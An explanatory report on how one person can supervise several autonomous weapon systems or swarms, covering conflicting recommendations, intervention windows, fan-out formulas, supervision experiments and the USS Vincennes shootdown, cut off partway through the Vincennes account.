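# Human supervision of several autonomous weapon systems and swarms

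## One supervisor, several weapon systems: the basic ideas

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator (US defence policy uses nearly the same words). *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) says that armed forces have used such weapons for decades in narrow roles, typically against incoming missiles that leave people too little time to react. Armed forces increasingly want one person to supervise several weapon systems at once, or a swarm of machines that coordinate with one another. The supervisor watches systems that act largely by themselves and steps in when needed. This is difficult when the systems give conflicting advice, especially when there is little time to resolve the conflict.

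In an invented case, a supervisor at an air base sits in front of three screens. The left one belongs to a missile battery, whose computer has detected an object approaching from the north and recommends shooting it down. The middle one belongs to a group of patrol drones, whose software has the same object on camera, labels it a friendly drone returning home and recommends holding fire. The right one belongs to a gun system that can fire without anyone's approval. Its countdown shows twenty seconds until the gun opens fire on the object, unless the supervisor presses the veto button. The battery's computer and the drones' software can disagree like this even when both are working as their makers intended.

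### Supervising instead of steering

Engineers call the supervisor's job human supervisory control. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, defines it as a process in which a person intermittently receives feedback from a computer and gives it commands, while the computer stays connected to the task itself. The computer processes sensor data and sends it to a display, and the supervisor's commands go back through the computer. The supervisor therefore rarely sees the object in the sky directly, and can often check what one computer shows only by comparing it with another.

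*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) describes the work with drones as three nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft stable in flight. The middle loop is navigation, which covers waypoints, timing and avoiding dangerous areas. The outermost loop covers decisions about the mission and the payload, such as a camera or a weapon. Monitoring the aircraft's health spans all three. One person can handle several aircraft only if automation takes over flight and navigation, because keeping even one aircraft steady by hand demands a great deal of attention.

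With a person in the loop, the machine waits for approval before firing, while with a person on the loop, it fires unless that person stops it. Cummings and colleagues call these management by consent and management by exception. Under management by exception, the operator has a limited time to veto the computer's decision. Some air-defence systems allow both, and the crew chooses according to circumstances.

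The difference matters most when the supervisor answers too late. With a supervisor in the loop, the weapon then does not fire and a real missile may get through, whereas with a supervisor on the loop, it fires, perhaps at a friendly aircraft. In the scene above, spending the full twenty seconds comparing the left and middle screens has the same effect as choosing to shoot.

### Why one person for many machines

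Each drone today usually needs at least one trained operator, who directs it by remote control through all but the most basic tasks (Breaking Defense, 2026). Porat and colleagues write that managers want fewer operators per drone because this would reduce costs and training. Paul Scharre, a former US Army infantryman who writes on military robotics, argues in War on the Rocks' *Commanding the Swarm* that it could also let the same number of personnel bring more combat power to a fight.

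Another reason is that an enemy can jam the radio link that a drone under constant remote control needs. Machines that steer themselves depend much less on it. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes cargo drones that fly as a group through enemy jamming without satellite navigation, with one operator taking manual control only in the final minutes.

A cooperating swarm can also react to changes around it faster than a group in which one person controls each vehicle, according to *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX. The US Department of War has similar hopes for its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software meant to let one operator direct a mixed fleet. An official quoted in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) expects such software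 to cut workload and make forces more responsive.

The supervisor may not be able to keep up with that. When the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2026) announced the competition for this software, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan asked both that the human always understand "what the system is doing and why" and that operations run at "increased speed and tempo". Both requests are reasonable, but a higher tempo leaves the human less time to understand the system.

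Some researchers would put more people in the control room. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for a safe number of humans:

$$N_h = N_v + N_p + 1$$

Here $N_v$ is the number of vehicles, $N_p$ is the number of payloads on them, and the extra person is a safety officer. Four drones with one payload each would need nine people. Automated flight and navigation weaken the case for one person per vehicle, so a modern system of this size may need closer to five. This automation does less to replace the people who watch the payloads, whose job on an armed drone includes the decision to fire.

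### Independent systems, networks and swarms

"Several systems under one supervisor" can describe quite different jobs, depending on how much data the machines exchange.

Independent systems exchange no information with each other. Each has its own sensors, its own computer and usually its own display, so the supervisor sees several separate pictures of the same sky. The supervisor can command each system individually by approving or vetoing a shot, assigning another target or switching the system off. Disagreements between systems are visible, and a fault in one does not spread to the others. However, the supervisor has to do all the comparing mentally. Porat and colleagues explain that people who switch between sources, as the supervisor does between displays, can lose their orientation and respond more slowly and less accurately.

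When the systems are networked, they share their data, and software does part of the comparing by merging their reports before anything reaches the screen. Cummings and colleagues call this data fusion, meaning that raw information from disparate sources is filtered and sorted into relevant groups. The supervisor sees one common picture and can still command individual systems through it, for instance by giving a target to the gun and not to the missile battery. This makes the supervisor's work easier but hides some information. Kayser and Pletsch warn that fused sensor data makes it less clear which characteristics of an object may trigger an attack. Shared data can also make agreement between systems look like stronger evidence than it is. If the battery and the gun both show "hostile" because both received that label from the same radar, the supervisor has only one piece of evidence.

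In a swarm, the members use the shared data to divide the work among themselves. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, stress that a large number of systems is not necessarily a swarm. They consider it impossible and counterproductive to control a swarm's units directly, so humans have to command the group as a whole. Scharre's examples of such commands are disperse, encircle, attack and evade. A supervisor could also mark some places on the map as attractive and others as repellent, and leave the movements to the swarm.

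Deciding what the supervisor should see is harder. A display of every member would overwhelm most people, and a summary of the group can leave out the one member that is about to attack the wrong vehicle. The supervisor also cannot simply work out the details from the command, because Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method that explains how rules for individual members produce the behaviour of the group. Kayser and Pletsch add that one drone's malfunction can affect the others, or even the whole swarm. Scharre writes that controllers will need to know when a correction improves the result and when it makes it worse.

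People use the word "swarm" loosely. According to Kayser and Pletsch, most of the "swarms" the public sees are either remotely controlled or follow a pre-programmed route. The Ukrainian cargo drones are probably networked systems too, because central software calculates routes for the entire group and the operator can switch to any single drone with one click.

### How recommendations come to conflict

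Two recommendations conflict when the supervisor cannot follow both, or when they rest on incompatible assessments of the situation. The air base scene shows several ways this can happen.

The systems may have different sensors. The battery's radar measures distance and speed and detects a small, fast object approaching, while the patrol drones' camera shows a shape with familiar wings. Each sensor misses part of what the other detects, and an enemy can exploit this with a decoy that looks like an aircraft on radar but not on camera.

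The data on the two screens may also differ in age. If the report on one screen is eight seconds older than the report on the other, an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second appears in two places two kilometres apart, and one of them may lie inside a zone where the rules allow the battery to fire.

Conflict can also arise when both computers have identical data, because their designers gave them different objectives. Suppose that both estimate the probability that the object is hostile at $p = 0.4$. Let $C_w$ be the cost of shooting down a friend and $C_h$ the cost of letting an enemy through. Shooting then has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_w$ and holding fire has an expected cost of $p\,C_h$, so shooting is the better choice whenever

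$$p > \frac{C_w}{C_w + C_h}$$

If the battery's designers treated missing an enemy as four times worse than killing a friend, the threshold is 0.2 and the computer recommends firing. If the drones' designers weighted the two errors the other way round, their threshold is 0.8 and the software recommends holding. Real systems need not calculate this explicitly, but any rule for recommending fire involves some trade-off between the two errors. More data will not necessarily settle such a disagreement, because somebody still has to decide which error is worse.

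A track is a computer's running record of one detected object, with its position, motion and supposed identity. Two computers can hold tracks that match in position and motion but differ in identity, for example because only one computer received a friendly drone's identification signal. They can also fail to recognise that both tracks describe the same object, in which case the supervisor sees two aircraft where there is one.

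Finally, the computers may have matching information about everything in the sky but need the same resource, such as the last interceptor missile, a radio channel or a piece of airspace. For example, the patrol drones' software may propose sending a drone closer for a better look, through airspace the gun is about to fire into.

These cases can look much the same on the screens, with "engage" on one and "hold" on another, but they call for different responses. A supervisor can deal with old data by comparing time stamps, while competition for a missile requires a decision about priorities. With independent systems, the supervisor knows there is a disagreement to resolve. In a network, the fusion software may have already picked a label, and in a swarm, the members may have already resolved the disagreement, for example by a vote. The supervisor then receives a single recommendation with no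 sign of the disagreement.

### The intervention window

The intervention window is the time between the first usable warning and the last moment when a person's command can change the outcome. It opens when a sensor has collected enough data for a warning, which is before the warning appears on a screen. It closes when the weapon can no longer respond, which is at launch for a munition that accepts no commands in flight.

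Six things use up this time, and a command works only if they all fit into the window $W$:

$$t_{detect} + t_{transmit} + t_{notice} + t_{understand} + t_{decide} + t_{return} \le W$$

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the window at the air base is 28 seconds long. The software takes 6 seconds to turn raw sensor data into a detected object, and the alert takes 2 more to reach the control room, so the countdown starts at 20 seconds. The supervisor is looking at the left screen and takes 5 seconds to notice it. A veto needs 2 seconds to travel back and take effect. That leaves the supervisor 13 seconds to find out why two computers disagree and decide what to do.

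Faster machines shorten some of these terms, but they can also shorten the window if the weapon reaches the point of firing sooner. Jamming delays both the information going to the supervisor and the command coming back. In a swarm, the command takes longer to work than it might appear, because enough members have to change what they are doing. A long countdown does not help if the link to the weapon is down. Boulanin and colleagues make the general point that a supervisor with a veto needs both the time to intervene and a mechanism for doing so.

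The noticing term is easy to underestimate. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) warn in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* that in time-critical work, a person who fails to turn to the most important task in time can cause a catastrophe. Long quiet periods make such failures likely. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) considers it unreasonable to expect people in a largely passive role to stay vigilant.

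Understanding depends on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. In Puscas's example, a tactical commander perceives where the aircraft are, comprehends how they affect the commander's objectives, and projects how and where they will attack. A supervisor who has been following events already has most of this awareness when the alert comes, but one who has not must build it within the time window. More reliable automation tends to make the second case more common, because it gives supervisors little reason to pay attention.

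Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Boulanin and colleagues consider the risk high when people have several tasks or control several systems at once. Conflicting recommendations don't necessarily prevent it, since a hurried supervisor can go with whichever system has been right more often. The bias is also hard for an outsider to detect when the supervisor is on the loop, because a supervisor who trusted the gun too much and one who never saw the countdown both leave the veto button untouched. People can also make the opposite error. After seeing many false alarms, they may ignore a correct warning or override a system without good reason.

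All of this assumes one alert at a time. Suppose another twenty-second countdown, for a different object, appears five seconds after the first. The supervisor finishes with the first object eighteen seconds after its countdown appeared. By then the second countdown has seven seconds left, and a veto takes two seconds to travel back. That leaves the supervisor five seconds to deal with the second object, instead of the thirteen available if it had appeared alone. The maximum number of machines one person can supervise acceptably, which researchers call fan-out, depends largely on how often alerts overlap and how long each can wait.

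## One operator and four simulated drones: the MIT experiment

The usual formula for fan-out comes from research on ground robots in the early 2000s and uses only two quantities. Neglect time, $NT$, is how long a supervisor can leave a machine alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Olsen and Goodrich used it to measure a robot's autonomy in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. Interaction time, $IT$, is how long the supervisor needs to understand one machine's problem, decide what to do and give the command.

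Suppose that a machine works well for 60 seconds on its own and then needs 15 seconds of attention. Its full cycle lasts 75 seconds. The supervisor spends 15 of them on this machine, and every further machine of the same kind takes another 15, so five machines fill the cycle:

$$FO = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1 = \frac{60}{15} + 1 = 5$$

The ratio $NT/IT$ is the number of other machines the supervisor can help while one machine runs alone, and the 1 is that machine itself. The supervisor finishes with the fifth machine just as the first one needs help again. This works only if the machines need help one after another at even intervals, and the supervisor notices every problem immediately and never pauses.

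### Waiting for the supervisor

Real machines often have to wait for help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this wait time, $WT$, to the formula (UAVs are unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones):

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

If each machine in the example waits 15 seconds before the supervisor gets to it, the capacity falls from five machines to $60/30 + 1 = 3$.

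Part of the wait time is queueing. People can solve only one complex problem at a time, so when two machines need help together, one waits until the supervisor has finished with the other. The rest arises when a machine needs help but the supervisor has lost situation awareness and does not realise it. Cummings and Mitchell write that these waits can last from seconds to minutes. Quicker decisions or a second supervisor would shorten the queue but do little about problems that go unnoticed.

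The corrected formula is rough. It counts waiting as if it used up the supervisor's time, but while one machine waits in the queue, the supervisor is busy with another, so some time is counted twice. Wait time also grows with the number of machines, so the result depends on how many machines the person was supervising when the waits were measured. Cummings and Mitchell call the result an upper limit, more conservative than the original one, and do not present it as an accurate prediction.

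### Four alerts at once

Both formulas work with averages, and averages hide what happens when problems cluster. Suppose that four machines raise an alert at the same moment. Each alert takes 15 seconds to deal with, and each intervention window closes after 35 seconds. The supervisor finishes with one alert after 15 seconds and with another after 30. A third would take until second 45, which is ten seconds too late. The supervisor therefore answers two of the four in time, although the original formula allows five such machines. In general, the number of simultaneous alerts $n$ that one person can answer is the largest whole number for which

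$$n \times IT \le W$$

where $W$ is the length of the window.

Suppose that each alert comes with contradictory advice from two computers, and that reconciling it adds 10 seconds. The supervisor finishes the first alert after 25 seconds and would finish the second after 50, so only one of the four gets an answer in time. The other three weapons hold fire if the supervisor is in the loop, but fire without review if the supervisor is on the loop.

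A short lapse of attention can do as much damage as the contradictory advice. Even if each alert takes only 15 seconds to handle, a supervisor who looks elsewhere for the first six seconds finishes the second alert at second 36, one second too late.

### The simulator and its four drones

Cummings and Mitchell built a simulator to find out how long such waits are. In it, one person supervised four identical drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. The drones flew their planned routes by themselves. The operator followed them on a map, rerouted them when threats or targets changed, and answered questions from a simulated superior in a chat window. The operator could also ask to move a target's deadline. A request made fifteen minutes ahead almost always succeeded, but one made just before the deadline always failed, so an operator who noticed a problem late had fewer ways to solve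 it.

Each participant worked with one of four levels of automation:

- At the manual level, a table listed the times for each drone's targets and the next action the person should take.
- At the passive level, a coloured timeline showed the same schedule, so that clashes between drones were easy to see.
- At the active level, the computer also highlighted periods when several drones would need the person at once, and recommended changes to the schedule. Following a recommendation removed one clash but sometimes created another.
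- At the "superactive" level, the computer armed and fired the weapons under management by exception once the rules of engagement allowed it, with 30 seconds for a veto.

Twelve people took part, three at each level. Nine were reserve officer trainees or active-duty officers, and nine had experience as pilots, but none had operated drones in service. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with thirteen.

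Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting, 63% in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. This waiting averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queueing and 82 seconds while the operator was solving a drone's problem. Some participants forgot to arm and fire at a target and left the drone circling. Others let a drone fly into a threat area without trying to redirect it.

When Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting times from the harder session into the formula, the predicted capacity fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the level of automation. The smallest drop, 36%, was under management by exception. The computer had taken over arming and firing, which removed much of the routine work, but people still failed to notice when a plan needed changing. In the example above, a 36% cut would reduce the five machines to about three, and a 67% cut would reduce them to fewer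 than two.

Cummings and Mitchell had expected people at the active level to miss few problems, because they would be constantly working with the drones. In the harder session, however, these people overlooked problems for significantly longer than people under management by exception. Whenever they had a free moment, they tried to improve the schedule by working on clashes that the computer predicted for later, and they lost track of what the drones were doing at that moment. Their queues were also no shorter than those of people with the plain table.

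With three people per level of automation, the comparison between levels is weak evidence. Participants also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 240 seconds in the time problems went unnoticed, almost as large as the average. Across both sessions, the level of automation had no statistically significant effect on this time. The finding that unnoticed problems cause more delay than queues is better supported, because it draws on all twelve participants and holds in both sessions.

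The capacity figures also need care because every participant had four drones, so nobody observed what happens with three or six. The 36% and 67% were calculated from measured waits. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, to fit a strike of several hours into half an hour. This shortened the periods in which a drone could do without help, so a real mission might allow more drones per person, but it would also leave much more time for boredom.

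Wait times also do not show whether the people with a veto stopped the right shots. A supervisor who lets every countdown run out creates no queue, even if some of those shots should have been stopped.

### Busy for more than 70% of the time

Researchers can also measure a supervisor's utilisation, which is the share of total time the person spends actively working on a task, including perceiving and thinking. Cummings and Mitchell cite several earlier studies in which performance became significantly worse once utilisation passed 70%.

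It may seem odd that people should struggle while they still have almost a third of their time free. Part of the explanation is that free time does not arrive when the supervisor needs it. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where alerts come at random moments and vary in length, the average wait before the supervisor starts on an alert is

$$\text{wait} = \frac{u}{1-u} \times IT$$

where $u$ is the utilisation. With an average interaction of 15 seconds, the waits are:

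| Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 15 seconds |
| 70% | 35 seconds |
| 80% | 60 seconds |
| 90% | 135 seconds |

At 70%, the average wait equals the 35-second window from the example. With only a few machines, the real waits would be shorter, because a machine that is already waiting does not raise a second alert. The curve is still useful because it shows that waits grow faster at higher percentages. Going from 50% to 70% adds 20 seconds, and going from 70% to 90% adds 100.

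The supervisor also needs free time to check machines that have raised no alert, because that is how a person notices a problem the software has missed. This checking is the first task a supervisor drops when the queue fills up. The 70% figure is a rule of thumb from simulations, and the model has no sudden break there. A supervisor who is busy only 20% of the time is not necessarily safe either, because long quiet periods make people less vigilant.

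In the example with 60 seconds of neglect time and 15 seconds of interaction, each machine takes up 20% of the supervisor's time. Three machines take up 60% and four take up 80%, so the rule allows three. If contradictory advice lengthens each interaction to 25 seconds, one machine takes up about 29%, and the rule allows only two.

### Missiles and maze robots

One of the studies behind the 70% figure was an experiment on the Tactical Tomahawk that Cummings and Guerlain published in 2007. Unlike earlier versions, this cruise missile can receive a new target in flight. Cummings describes the simulator in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*. One screen showed the missiles and targets on a map, and the other showed which missiles could still reach which targets. The 42 participants came from the US Navy.

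Cummings and colleagues report that participants supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles, with new targets appearing every two or four minutes. Performance was significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12 at both speeds, so the limit could lie anywhere between 12 and 16. It is less clear whether situation awareness also deteriorated at 16 missiles. Cummings and colleagues write that it did, but Cummings found no significant difference between workload levels and suspected that the test questions themselves might have distracted participants.

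The instructors had repeatedly told participants that answering questions in the chat window was the least important task, but many answered all of them before turning to an urgent request to redirect a missile. Those who were still answering ten seconds after such a request tended to score worse overall. Cummings calls this analysis exploratory because the experiment was not designed to test it. The behavior resembles what happened at the active level in the drone experiment, where people also kept working on something useful instead of turning to a more urgent problem.

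In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) compared the largest number of vehicles that one person controlled effectively in earlier studies. The limit was four or five when the computer helped with navigation but a person approved its suggestions about the mission. It reached eight to twelve only with more automation. People could handle twelve Tomahawk missiles because the missiles flew and navigated entirely by themselves and travelled one way at high speed, which left a person little to do beyond choosing targets. The comparison is approximate, because the reviewers had to estimate the levels of automation afterwards and most of the studies relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable.

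The task can matter even more than the automation. Porat and colleagues asked five experienced military drone operators to monitor the technical health of many drones, such as their engines and communications. With good displays, one person could manage about 15, and operators reported feeling that they were losing control once the 17th arrived. In another test, ten experienced operators each used the cameras of three drones to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Seven gave up before the end. The number of drones one person can supervise is therefore not much use without a description of the work.

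In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood gave each person 18 simulated robots, far more than anyone could use, and counted how many were moving on average as the person searched a maze for ten targets. They also drew, as an illustration, a plateau after which additional robots bring diminishing returns. They suggested that it might lie between 4 and 12 robots, but did not measure it because they decided that locating it would take too many trials. Becker, Ertel and McLurkin (2014), in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments*, incorrectly credit them with finding a plateau of about eight robots.

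Their simplest robot stopped at every obstacle. A second type bounced off obstacles, and a third planned a route around those within its sensor range. The average number of robots in motion was:

| Robot | 35% of the maze blocked | 22% of the maze blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a route | 5.11 | 9.09 |

Faster robots lowered the number of robots one person could keep moving, because they ran into trouble sooner. At the highest speed Olsen and Wood tried with the simplest robot, the number was 0.89, so people could not keep even one robot moving all the time. With the robots and maze difficulty unchanged, a lower screen resolution that forced people to scroll around the maze cut the number for the route-planning robots from 5.11 to 3.97. The numbers were much higher in races with cash prizes than in earlier sessions,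 where some of the paid participants had made little effort.

Olsen and Wood also used a slightly different formula, which explains the 1 at the end of the original one. They divided a robot's activity time, $AT$, by the interaction time. If $O$ is the share of the interaction during which the robot keeps working, then

$$AT = NT + O \times IT \quad\text{and so}\quad FO = \frac{AT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + O$$

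When $O = 1$, as with a car that keeps moving while somebody steers it, this is the original formula. When $O = 0$, as with a factory robot that stands still during setup, the result is one lower because Olsen and Wood count only working robots. Published limits can therefore differ partly because researchers chose to count different things.

### Where the formula stops working

Cummings and Mitchell's formula is for identical machines. The supervisor at the imaginary air base has a missile battery, a group of patrol drones and a gun, and for such a mixture it makes more sense to add up the share of time that each one takes:

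$$\frac{IT_1}{NT_1 + IT_1} + \frac{IT_2}{NT_2 + IT_2} + \dots \le 1$$

Suppose that the drones need the supervisor's attention for 15 seconds in every 75, the battery for 30 in every 60 and the gun for 15 in every 300. Together they take up 20% + 50% + 5% = 75% of the supervisor's time. The supervisor is already past the 70% mark with only three systems, mostly because of the battery.

This sum still leaves out the time a person needs to reorient after switching between systems. Cummings and Mitchell wanted to measure that time separately, but they could not tell from mouse movements when somebody had understood a situation. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues suspect that the variety of tasks may limit people more than the number of vehicles.

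Olsen and Wood's results also suggest that interaction time increases with the number of robots, because people have to spend longer deciding which one to help and recalling its situation. Neglect time depends on the user as well as on the robot. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure it by leaving robots alone until they stopped making progress, and got figures that were far too high. Real users stepped in earlier, because they saw trouble ahead or did not trust the robot to get out of it. Users probably trusted the simulated robots, which never crashed, more than they would trust real ones, especially armed ones.

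Assuming that tasks are independent is a bigger problem for weapon systems. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, note that interactions between robots can strongly affect a team, but their analysis assumes independent tasks. An attack can trigger alerts on every system within seconds, whereas independent machines would get into difficulty at unrelated times and four alerts at once would be rare. Contradictory advice also makes the tasks dependent, since the supervisor has to check what the drones have detected before dealing with the battery's request to fire.

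Coordination can also reduce the supervisor's workload. If one command directs a whole swarm, adding robots need not mean more interactions. So a claim that one person can direct 100 robots does not necessarily contradict a fan-out of five.

The definition of neglect time also needs a fixed standard of acceptable performance. This suits a drone whose navigation slowly drifts, because a few extra seconds of waiting make its position only slightly worse. It suits a gun much less well, because the gun's performance may look acceptable until the countdown ends, and a second later it has shot down a friendly aircraft. That second would barely change an average taken over an hour of otherwise normal operation.

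Crandall and Cummings also object that two robots can have the same neglect time but perform very differently before they reach the threshold, and that a short interaction is not always better than a long one. For a supervisor with a veto, the quickest interaction is to accept the recommendation without checking it, so automation bias would look like an increase in capacity if interaction time were the only measure.

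### A ceiling is not a staffing level

A supervisor at the original ceiling is busy 100% of the time, well past the level at which performance falls. The best number of drones per person can be lower than that ceiling. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a model of a simulated mission with armed drones that accounted for fuel use, missed targets and delays. Performance was best with two to four drones per person and became significantly worse beyond about five.

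Average workload is also the wrong basis for staffing when a single missed alert can kill people. It would be safer to plan for the largest number of alerts that might plausibly arrive together and the shortest time in which somebody has to answer them. In the example, that gives two machines per supervisor, or one if contradictory advice is likely. This would look wasteful on most days because the supervisors would have little to do, and they would also need some way of staying alert.

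### Whether more operators help

In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo tested what a second operator adds. Of their 48 participants, 16 worked alone and 32 in pairs. They used six robots to search for simulated bombs inside buildings, or fourteen to search for bombs and mines. Partners saw the same map and could write to each other and command any robot.

Pairs did not achieve more per person than people working alone. In the version with mines, people working alone found an average of 28 of the 65 mines, and pairs found 30.5 between them. Whetten and colleagues think the task itself limited the results. Most mines lay near building entrances, and once somebody had cleared those, the rest were harder to find and mattered less. Pairs found more mines when one partner concentrated on the mine-sweeping robots, but this was a correlation, and nobody had assigned these roles.

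The second person did make the work easier. With fourteen robots, people in pairs reported 27% less time pressure and answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander. This may matter more to supervisors of weapons than the number of mines, because unnoticed problems were the main cause of waiting in the MIT experiment, and noticing them takes spare attention. Neither experiment tested that link directly.

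Whetten and colleagues then used a computer simulation to study spare capacity. Two operators with five robots each did better than one operator with ten, even after a 20% deduction for the effort of communicating. A single operator did best using only half of the available capacity. These results follow partly from the simulation's design, in which extra attention improved a robot's performance up to a maximum. An operator who interferes with a machine that is doing well could make it worse.

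Porat and colleagues found that the benefit depended on the size of the team. Experienced operators watched a building through drone cameras and reported vehicles entering and leaving. Two operators with two drones did about as well as one operator with two drones and extra software tools. With three drones, a team of three missed 1% of the vehicles and a single operator with the tools missed 3%. But a quarter of the team's reports were duplicates, compared with 8% for the single operator. The team also took 13 minutes to settle into the mission, while the single operator took three and a half. With four drones, single operators felt lost and sometimes ignored one of the video feeds, while teams of four spent much of their time talking to each other to coordinate.

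Duplicate reports about a car are a nuisance, but two people supervising weapons might both use their time to respond on the same alert while another expires, or they might give opposite commands. In Whetten and colleagues' experiment, a robot that received opposite commands followed the latest one. A gun crew would need to agree beforehand whether one person may cancel another's veto.

Two supervisors can handle the four simultaneous alerts if each alert takes 15 seconds and they split the work evenly. If contradictory advice raises the time per alert to 25 seconds, the alerts require four supervisors, who have at most ten seconds to decide who handles which alert.

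## Air defence crews and networked computers: the Vincennes and Patriot

On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle in the Persian Gulf, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an approaching Airbus, Iran Air Flight 655 to Dubai, for an Iranian fighter. They shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army crews using the Patriot air-defence system shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen.

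The Vincennes had Aegis, a combat system that tracks many objects at once and shares the tracks with other ships. Aegis relied on people to identify aircraft, and in this engagement it fired only on a person's order. Patriot's software, by contrast, classified the objects its radar tracked and could run much of an engagement automatically.

### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

Iranian gunboats had fired at the ship's helicopter that morning, and at 06:43 Greenwich time the Vincennes opened fire on them. Four minutes later the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport with both civil and military traffic, 27 minutes behind schedule. The ranges and altitudes below come mostly from the ship's computer tapes, which investigators analysed for the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988):

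| Time | Range (nautical miles) | Altitude (feet) | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | The radar detects the aircraft |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 | The ship sends its first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship announces that it will fire at 20 miles |
| 06:52 | 20 | about 10,000 | The captain decides to wait |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | The frigate USS Sides sends a last warning |
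| 06:54:00 | 12 | 12,370 | Five seconds later, the captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The missile hits |

The crew had seven minutes and five seconds between detecting the aircraft and deciding to fire. Captain Will Rogers learned of a possible threat only about three minutes and 40 seconds before his decision, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other one pointed at the boats, and books and equipment fell off the desks in the control room. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry as commander of US forces in the region, wrote that the captain made the actual decision in less than a minute.

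The report of an F-14 came from one operator's small side display. Warships identify aircraft using identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the ship sends a radio query and a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code. The airliner gave the code 6760 throughout, in a mode that both civil and military aircraft use. However, the side display briefly showed the code 1100 in a military mode, and the ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used this code.

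The side display picked up answers from only one distance at a time, and this distance did not follow the selected aircraft automatically. The operator selected the airliner as it left the airport, then did not change the distance for almost 90 seconds. Investigators concluded that the display could have picked up a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas, because the weather that day let radio signals travel unusually far. The main computer never linked the military code to the airliner. A colleague who queried the aircraft again received an answer only in the shared mode, which did not rule out a fighter.

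The crew had few other ways to check what the aircraft was. The radar could not show its size, and nobody could see it. The control room had a flight timetable, but the airliner was late. It also did not answer the radio warnings, but this was weak evidence that it was hostile, because the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. The pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to listen to the distress frequency. One officer stood up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised his hand to show that he had heard.

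The Vincennes crew fired the missiles manually. The captain had to turn a key, and other people had to select a weapon and assign a radar to guide it. One officer pressed the wrong button several times, while a colleague had to request the guidance radar more than 20 times before the system accepted. These steps gave the crew several chances to stop the launch, but everyone involved was working from the same wrong identification.

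### Climbing or descending

The airliner climbed from take-off until the missile hit it, but when it was between 15 and 12 miles away, the operator who coordinated the ship's tactical information began to report that it was descending. He believed he was watching an F-14 and worried that the gunboats were distracting his superiors, so he repeated the warning whenever the voice circuit was free, and by the end he was shouting. Investigators estimated that 20 to 30 seconds passed between his first report and the decision to fire.

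Three colleagues also believed that the aircraft was descending, but the inquiry could not establish whether they had concluded this independently. If they had only heard it on the voice circuit, their agreement came from one person's error and gave the captain no additional evidence.

Anyone with a console could have checked the altitude on a small readout. The captain's main adviser on air defence had a readout directly in front of him but did not consult it. He later explained, "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The captain was following the battle on large screens, which could not show altitude in real time.

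Navy medical experts suggested that stress had led the operator to fit what he saw to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". A simpler explanation, also in the inquiry, is that the operator may have read out the falling range and his listeners may have taken it for the altitude, or that he may have confused the two numbers himself.

The reviewers disagreed about how much the error mattered. Crist wrote that the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this report alone had settled the decision, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship. Crowe is right that a climb would not have proved the aircraft harmless. But the inquiry also calls altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent, so a correct report might at least have made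 the captain reassess the threat.

### One track number, two aircraft

Ships that share tracks need a common number for each object. The Vincennes reported the airliner as track 4474, and a minute later the Sides reported it as 4131. The Vincennes's computer correctly matched the two tracks, kept the number 4131 and dropped 4474.

At 06:51, the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the data link and used the number 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. Anyone on the Vincennes who still used the airliner's old number would now get the strike aircraft's details instead.

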